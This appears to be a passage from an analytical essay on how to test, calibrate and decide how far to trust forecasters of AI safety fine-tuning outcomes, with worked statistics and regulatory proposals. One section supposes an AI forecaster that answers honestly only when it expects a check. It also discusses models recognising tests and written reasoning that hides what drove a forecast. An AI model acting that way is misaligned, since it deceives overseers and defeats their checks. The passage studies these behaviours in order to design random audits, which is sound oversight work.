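The team with the flattering model could combine the better parts of these designs. It should record three possible outcomes for each method: flattery falls, changes too little to matter, or rises. It can use a few benign fine-tuning runs to set the thresholds between them before it seals any forecasts. If it also measures flattery in open-ended conversations, it should fix the judge and the scoring threshold at the same time, because the results depend on both.

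The Brier score extends to three outcomes by adding up the squared error for each. Suppose the forecaster gives a method a 60% chance of reducing flattery, a 30% chance of changing it little and a 10% chance of increasing it. If flattery falls, the score is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. If flattery changes little, the score is 0.6² + 0.7² + 0.1² = 0.86. A forecast that gives each outcome a one-third chance always scores 0.67.

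Small tests of this kind require little compute. Wang, Xu and colleagues took 28 to 42 minutes on one GPU to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter model on one of their datasets. At 42 minutes per run, fine-tuning on 20 datasets three times each would take 42 hours on one GPU.

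## Deciding how far to rely on a tested forecaster

After enough sealed tests, the team with the flattering model has a record of forecasts and outcomes and can consider using the forecaster to save work. Before the team applies a safety fine-tuning method to the model it will release, it does a test run on a copy and measures how the copy behaves. The team could skip the test run if the forecaster predicts a low enough risk of failure.

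Suppose the team has sealed 200 forecasts about safety fine-tuning. Each gives the probability that a method will make some failure mode worse by more than an agreed margin, and the team did a test run every time. (The example is invented, and the calculations are original.)

| Forecast risk | Forecasts | Average forecast | Expected failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 60 | 3% | 1.8 | 1 |
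| 5% to 20% | 70 | 12% | 8.4 | 14 |
| 20% to 50% | 40 | 34% | 13.6 | 18 |
| Over 50% | 30 | 70% | 21.0 | 22 |

The team would skip test runs only for forecasts in the top row. One of those 60 methods caused a failure, a rate of 1.7%, but the true rate p could be much higher. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the team would see at most one failure only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ + 60p(1 − p)⁵⁹ = 0.05

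Solving this gives an upper bound of about 7.7%.

### Which past cases count

The bound applies to a new case only if the 60 past cases are a suitable reference class for it. Before looking at the outcomes, the team should define that class by the models, training methods, kinds of failure and version of the forecaster.

A team that groups cases after seeing the results can leave a failure out of the group it relies on. Suppose 48 of the 60 methods used supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and 12 used reinforcement learning. If the only failure was among the 12, the upper bound on the failure rate is 6.1% for the supervised cases and 34% for the reinforcement learning cases. Separating them is reasonable if the team had already planned to, but the 6.1% is too optimistic if the failure prompted the split.

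A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer cases, so its bound is usually higher. No formula settles this trade-off, so the team has to judge which differences from the new case are likely to affect the forecaster's errors.

The record must also include every forecast. *Masked Erosion* (2026), a study of how self-improving AI agents lose their safeguards, is a good example. The researchers froze and hashed their predictions before each round of experiments and released a verdict on every one. They also disclose that they froze some predictions after seeing related outcomes. Even though they were predicting their own experiments, 49 of their 177 predictions (28%) failed. Another 113 held, 9 held in part, and the researchers could not score the other 6.

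### Checking and correcting the probabilities

The forecasts in the top row look well calibrated, with 1.8 failures expected and one observed. If the forecasts in the second row were right, 14 or more failures would occur only about 4% of the time, so the forecaster probably understates these risks.

The team could correct for this, but it should fit the correction on one part of the record and test it on another. Suppose it starts with the first 100 forecasts by date. Failures followed 8 of the 35 in the second row, so the team decides to read these forecasts as 23% instead of 12%. In the later 100, failures followed only 6 of 35, or 17%, which is slightly closer to the original 12% than to the corrected 23%. Without this check, the team would have adopted a correction that partly reflected luck.

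A correction can also move forecasts into the low-risk group, for example by lowering a method's forecast risk from 7% to 4%. The team should then calculate the bound for the enlarged group from the later half only, because it used the earlier half to decide which cases belong in the group.

A good overall calibration figure is not enough to decide how far to rely on a forecaster. Chen and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 0.05 for their regression, compared with 0.11 to 0.12 for directly prompted frontier models. This error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across groups of forecasts with similar stated probabilities, weighted by group size. An average gap of 5 percentage points is good for many purposes, but a team that wants to act on a 1% forecast needs to know whether the real risk is 1% or 6%, which the average doesn't show.

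If the team has access to the forecaster's weights, it can look for a better measure of confidence than the stated one. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to estimate whether the model's forecast was correct. The probes were much better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. For two of the models, they trained each probe on 3,945 questions about world events, with three answers to each. A team with 200 forecasts would probably have to train its probe on other questions and use its own record to check whether the probe still works.

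### Setting the threshold from costs

Let C be the cost of a test run and L the cost of a failure that the team misses by skipping it. If the test run would certainly reveal the failure, skipping is worthwhile when

p × L < C, or p < C / L

Suppose a missed failure costs 50 times as much as a test run. Skipping the test is then worthwhile only if the risk of a missed failure is below 1/50, or 2%. The observed rate of 1.7% is just under this limit, but the upper bound of 7.7% is far above it. At 7.7%, skipping tests would lose the team almost four times what it saved on average, so the record doesn't support skipping them.

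The table gives the number of low-risk cases needed to bring the 95% upper bound down to the limit. The third column follows from the 3/n rule.

| Cost of a missed failure, in test runs | Highest acceptable risk | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 20 | 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 50 | 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |

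About 150 cases without a failure would be enough for the team's purpose. But the team's record already contains one failure, so it would need 236 cases in total, which means 176 more without another failure. If the team changes the forecaster to fix the mistake, it would have to test the changed version as a new forecaster, on about 150 new cases without a failure.

The team can't avoid this by acting only on the lowest forecasts. Suppose 25 of the 60 forecasts were at most 2%, and none of those methods failed. The upper bound for that smaller group would be 11%, which is higher than before.

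A team trying to minimise its average costs should arguably use the expected risk instead of an upper bound. The expected risk depends on what the team assumed before it saw any results. If it treated every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, one failure in 60 cases gives an expected risk of 2/62, or 3.2%, which is still too high. Under the same assumption, 49 cases with no failures would be enough, compared with 149 for the upper bound. The upper bound is the better choice when a missed failure would harm other people, because the team then has an incentive to choose favourable assumptions.

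Test runs can also miss failures. If a test run catches only a share s of them, skipping it adds less expected loss, and the limit becomes C / (s × L). With s = 0.8, the limit in the example rises from 2% to 2.5%.

### Checking a random share of the skipped cases

Suppose the team finds a cheap way to undo a bad fine-tuning run, so a missed failure now costs only ten times as much as a test run. This raises the highest acceptable chance of failure for an untested run to 10%. The forecaster's record supports skipping tests when it predicts at most a 5% chance of failure, so the team starts doing so.

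Once the team starts relying on the forecaster, it learns about the forecasts it acts on only if it keeps testing some of them. It will be tempted to test the ones that surprise it. Suppose the forecaster gives 400 low-risk forecasts over the next year, and the team's experts expected trouble in 40 of those cases. The team tests those 40 and finds 4 failures.

That 10% failure rate is a poor estimate for the other 360 cases because the team checked only forecasts that surprised the experts. If the experts have any skill, the forecaster is more likely to be wrong where they disagree with it, so the checked cases make it look worse than it is. But some failures surprise both the experts and the forecaster, as emergent misalignment probably would have. The team never checks those forecasts because they seem unsurprising, so the 10% rate could also be too low.

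The team can fix this by also running a random 25% of the other 360 experiments. Suppose 2 of these 90 methods fail. Simply adding up the results gives 6 failures in 130 tests, or 4.6%, which is still too high because the team tested every surprising case but only a quarter of the rest. To correct for this, it divides each result by the probability that it would test that case:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

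Here N is the number of low-risk forecasts, yᵢ is 1 if case i failed and 0 if it didn't, and πᵢ is the probability that the team would test case i. The sum covers only the cases the team tested. Each failure among the surprising cases counts once, because π is 1, and each failure in the random sample counts four times, because π is 0.25. The estimate is (4 + 2 × 4) / 400, or 3%.

Based on 2 failures in 90 tested cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is 6.8% for the 360 unsurprising cases. It is about 7% for all 400 cases, including the 40 surprising ones, so the team can keep relying on the forecaster. The team has saved 270 test runs and probably missed about six failures. Missing them is as bad as losing 60 test runs, so the net saving is about 210 runs.

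The formula works only if every case has some chance of selection and the team records that chance in advance. If the team never tests the most expensive cases, π is zero for them and no weighting can correct for the missing results.

### From tested cases to untried ones

The random sample covers only experiments the team could have run. It is harder to decide whether the forecaster's record justifies trusting its forecast about an intervention that nobody can test yet. In AI safety, a *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two assumptions on which such arguments often depend. The first is that a model which doesn't show a capability in tests probably can't cause harm with it. The second is that evaluators will notice early signs before dangerous capabilities develop. It argues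 that developers should state and justify such assumptions.

The argument for trusting a forecaster can be set out in the same way:

1. The past forecasts were genuine, with no leaked results and no missing failures.
2. The measured outcomes match the harm that the team wants to avoid.
3. The record is large enough to rule out luck.
4. The new case resembles the tested ones in whatever affects the forecaster's errors.
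5. The forecaster answers the new question in the same way as it answered the tested ones.
6. Therefore, the failure rate in the record is a reasonable guide to the risk in the new case.

Sealing can support the premise about leakage, careful measurement the one about outcomes, and a large sample the one about luck. The premise of similarity is much harder to support, because nobody has results from the new kind of case. The new cases don't have to look like the tested ones, since a forecaster could be just as accurate about an unfamiliar method that works for familiar reasons. It could also fail on a familiar-looking method that interacts unexpectedly with a new model.

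#### Larger models

Chen and colleagues tested their forecaster on models stronger than those it had learned from, and it kept much of its skill, which gives the premise some support. Its average AUROC was about the same as when they held out models and datasets at random. So within the range they tested, moving to stronger models doesn't seem to have made forecasting much harder.

That may be because most of the forecaster's skill comes from judging the dataset, which is the same whichever model the developer trains on it. If so, the result is reassuring only as long as stronger models respond to the data in roughly the same way, and a model that can recognise tests or reason about its own training might respond differently.

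The strongest held-out models were also weaker than the language models making the forecasts, so the test doesn't show whether a forecaster can predict the behaviour of a system more capable than itself, which is the case that matters most for future alignment work. A tester could learn more by fitting the forecaster to the weakest models and measuring its error at each step up in capability. If the error grows with each step, the tester has reason to expect a larger error at the next one. A flat error over many steps would strengthen the case for extrapolating, though a sudden change could still follow.

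#### New training methods

Chen and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so their results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning, where a model can discover behaviour absent from the training data. In ordinary machine learning, Gemini 3.1 Pro showed skill at forecasting fine-tuning losses but not reinforcement learning rewards.

New methods can also cause failures that nobody has thought to ask about. "Calculator hacking" first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a forecaster limited to a list of known failure modes would not have been asked about it. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that an automated audit of their simulated conversations would have caught it before release. But they consider this limited evidence that the audit would catch other failures, because it was a single, fairly common behaviour. Chen and colleagues suggest forecasting whether a dataset will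 cause any misalignment, and testing this by hiding some failure modes from the forecaster during training. This would at least measure how well the forecaster handles kinds of failure it hasn't seen.

#### Rare and severe failures

If a missed failure costs 10,000 times as much as a test run, the acceptable risk is 0.01%, and the team would need about 30,000 cases without a failure to show that the risk is that low. No test of alignment forecasts is close to that size. A record of 200 forecasts may also contain only mild failures, and the team then couldn't use it to judge how well the forecaster predicts severe ones.

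Running the finished model on simulated conversations produces far more cases, but still too few to measure the rarest failures. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is far below that limit, but it would still occur about 100 times on a service with a billion conversations.

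Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations in which failures are more likely, then correcting for the uneven sampling with the same weighting as in the random audit. This approach can reduce the number of conversations needed by a large factor, but it depends on knowing which conversations are risky. It also can't help if the failure requires a tool or ability that no earlier conversation involved.

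Another option is to forecast milder versions of a severe failure, which occur more often. Like the premise about early signs in safety cases, this assumes that mild cases come first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. OpenAI expanded this caution six days after publication.

For rare and severe failures, a good forecasting record can justify adding precautions when the forecast is unfavorable, but not removing them when it is favorable. Adding precautions does little harm if the forecaster is wrong.

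### A forecaster that expects no check

A forecaster may answer untested questions differently from tested ones, even when the cases are similar. Suppose it gives its best estimate when it expects somebody to check the answer, and otherwise gives whichever answer serves another goal. It could be an AI system that acquired a goal during training, or a consultant who earns more when projects go ahead. If the team checks every forecast during a trial period and then stops, the forecaster's record will be excellent, but the team can't use it to judge later forecasts.

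Random, unannounced checking deals with much of this problem. The team seals each forecast before choosing which cases to test, and it chooses them by a random process that the forecaster can't predict. The questions must also be ordinary ones from the team's work, with nothing to mark any of them as tests. The forecaster then can't answer the checked questions differently, so the weighted failure rate applies to the unchecked ones as well. This holds whatever the forecaster's goals are, so the team doesn't need to determine them.

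Marks that give away a test are hard to avoid. OpenAI's simulations showed that language models can often tell a test from real use unless the test is built from real use. The simulations didn't study forecasters, though, and they don't show that any forecaster misleads its users.

Checking may also deter a forecaster that cares about the consequences. If a misleading answer gains the forecaster G when nobody checks it and loses it K when somebody does, misleading has a positive expected value for the forecaster only when (1 − π)G > πK, where π is the chance of a check. Checking more than G / (G + K) of the cases therefore removes the incentive. This threshold is 10% if K is nine times G. If a single success would gain the forecaster far more than it could ever lose, deterring it would require checking nearly every case.

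Random checking has three main limits.

- **It can miss a single lie.** If a forecaster misleads the team in 5% of cases, 60 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one. If it misleads the team only once in 400 cases, checking a quarter of them has a 25% chance of including that one.
- **It can't easily separate lies from mistakes.** An honest forecaster with a 3% failure rate would have about 12 failures in 400 low-risk cases. A strategic one could be very careful in most cases and use those 12 "mistakes" where they helped it most. The failure rate would be the same, but the damage might not be. The team can reduce this problem by checking expensive cases more often and weighting each failure by its cost.
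- **It can't cover questions that nobody can check.** The forecaster may recognise these from the question alone. If someone asks whether a method will keep a far more capable future system under control, no experiment can settle the answer today, and an intelligent forecaster would know that.

Reading the forecaster's explanation is not a reliable substitute for checking the forecast. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from forecasting prompts. In 23% of the cases where the removal had a large influence on the forecast, the written reasoning did not change to reflect it. When they planted false evidence instead, the written reasoning omitted its influence only 2.9% of the time. Probes of the model's internal activations tracked changes in its forecasts better than the written reasoning did, and predicted the direction of those changes in 84% of cases.

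Sarfati and colleagues call the probes "lie detectors", but their experiments concern incomplete explanations and gave the forecaster no reason to deceive. The probes were also trained on questions with known answers. Using them on questions whose answers can't be checked requires the further assumption that the model's internal workings are similar for both kinds of question.

The Scientist AI proposal aims to train a predictor whose answers never depend on their consequences. If this succeeded, the forecaster would by design answer questions the same way whether or not they were checked. Random checks could test this on ordinary questions, but the team would have to rely on the proof and its assumptions for questions that can't be checked.

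### Prediction evaluations

The same kind of test can be applied to the people who vouch for a model. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, proposes "prediction evaluations". Their purpose is to find out whether a developer understands its model well enough to say how it will behave outside the tests already run. In Chan's main example, a regulator that licenses high-risk models does the following:

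1. It takes the evaluations that the developer submitted and builds a new set on the same kind of task, perhaps with more varied inputs.
2. It puts the developer's staff in a monitored setting where they can't run the new evaluations.
3. It describes the new evaluations in detail.
4. It asks the staff to predict whether the model will succeed at each one.
5. It compares the predictions with the results.

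If the developer predicts little better than chance, the regulator could ask for more evaluations, require closer monitoring, or block release until the predictions improve. Chan uses 50% as the chance level for yes/no questions, which is too low if the model succeeds or fails at most of the tasks. A better standard, which Chan also suggests, is a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and training compute. A developer that can't beat this group has learned little from its own evaluations.

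Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. A developer that can't predict one more set of evaluations probably can't predict real use either. Passing shows that the developer can predict evaluations chosen by the regulator, but to conclude that it can also predict real use, we must again assume that real use is similar to those evaluations.

Chan notes that underestimating a dangerous capability may do more harm than overestimating it, so a regulator might penalise underestimates more heavily. Developers would then have a reason to exaggerate every capability. Chan suggests also judging the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalising consistent overestimation. It would be simpler to ask for probabilities, score them with the Brier score, and have the regulator account for the unequal harms when deciding what to require. For example, the regulator could require extra safeguards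 at a 2% risk while still rewarding the developer for honestly reporting 2%.

Chan's own main doubt is whether the predictions are worth the effort. An uncertain developer could run more evaluations, and if they all suggest that the model is safe, it may not matter that some results were surprising. People might also be so uniformly bad at predicting results that the scores wouldn't distinguish one developer from another. The first objection is strong where evaluations are cheap and cover most real uses, but weaker for situations that nobody can test, where the developer's understanding is all that a regulator can rely on.

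*Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, a forum post, proposes a stricter rule: developers would have to predict a model's outputs to gain approval. Every attempt would use new prompts, important areas could count for more, and developers might have to pass the test at regular points during training.

### Uptake in 2026

No developer or regulator appears to have adopted Chan's full procedure, but OpenAI has adopted part of it by publishing predictions about its own models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimates that about 56 in 100,000 of the model's replies would be flagged as possible harassment, before any other safeguards. Williams and colleagues measured 63 in 100,000 for GPT-5.4, so repeating that rate would have given a similar forecast. OpenAI calls the method experimental and acknowledges that some of its estimates are significantly biased.

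In June, OpenAI wrote that it had already used these simulations to inform decisions about mitigations and release. It reported that its predictions for several GPT-5 models were off by a median factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. It also noted that occasional large errors make it hard to act on an alarming forecast, because the simulation may be wrong. OpenAI continued to use the method for GPT-6 Astra. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many high-severity warnings as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

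These predictions can be checked, which improves on reporting test scores alone. But OpenAI chooses the categories, runs the simulation, grades the replies and measures the outcomes. In Chan's procedure, a regulator chooses the questions and controls what the developer can see.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. These estimates concern when capabilities will arrive, not the results of particular evaluations, and the measure that requires them doesn't provide for scoring them afterwards.

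CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the companies that signed the code have since met with the Commission to discuss forecasting, and considered combining their estimates into a view for the whole industry. A combined estimate might be more accurate, but the Commission couldn't tell from it which companies forecast well unless it also kept the individual estimates. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the next meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Commission's AI Office discussed with the companies using information about how models behave in real use to complement pre-release evaluations. If developers had to record their predictions first, the same information could be used to score those predictions.
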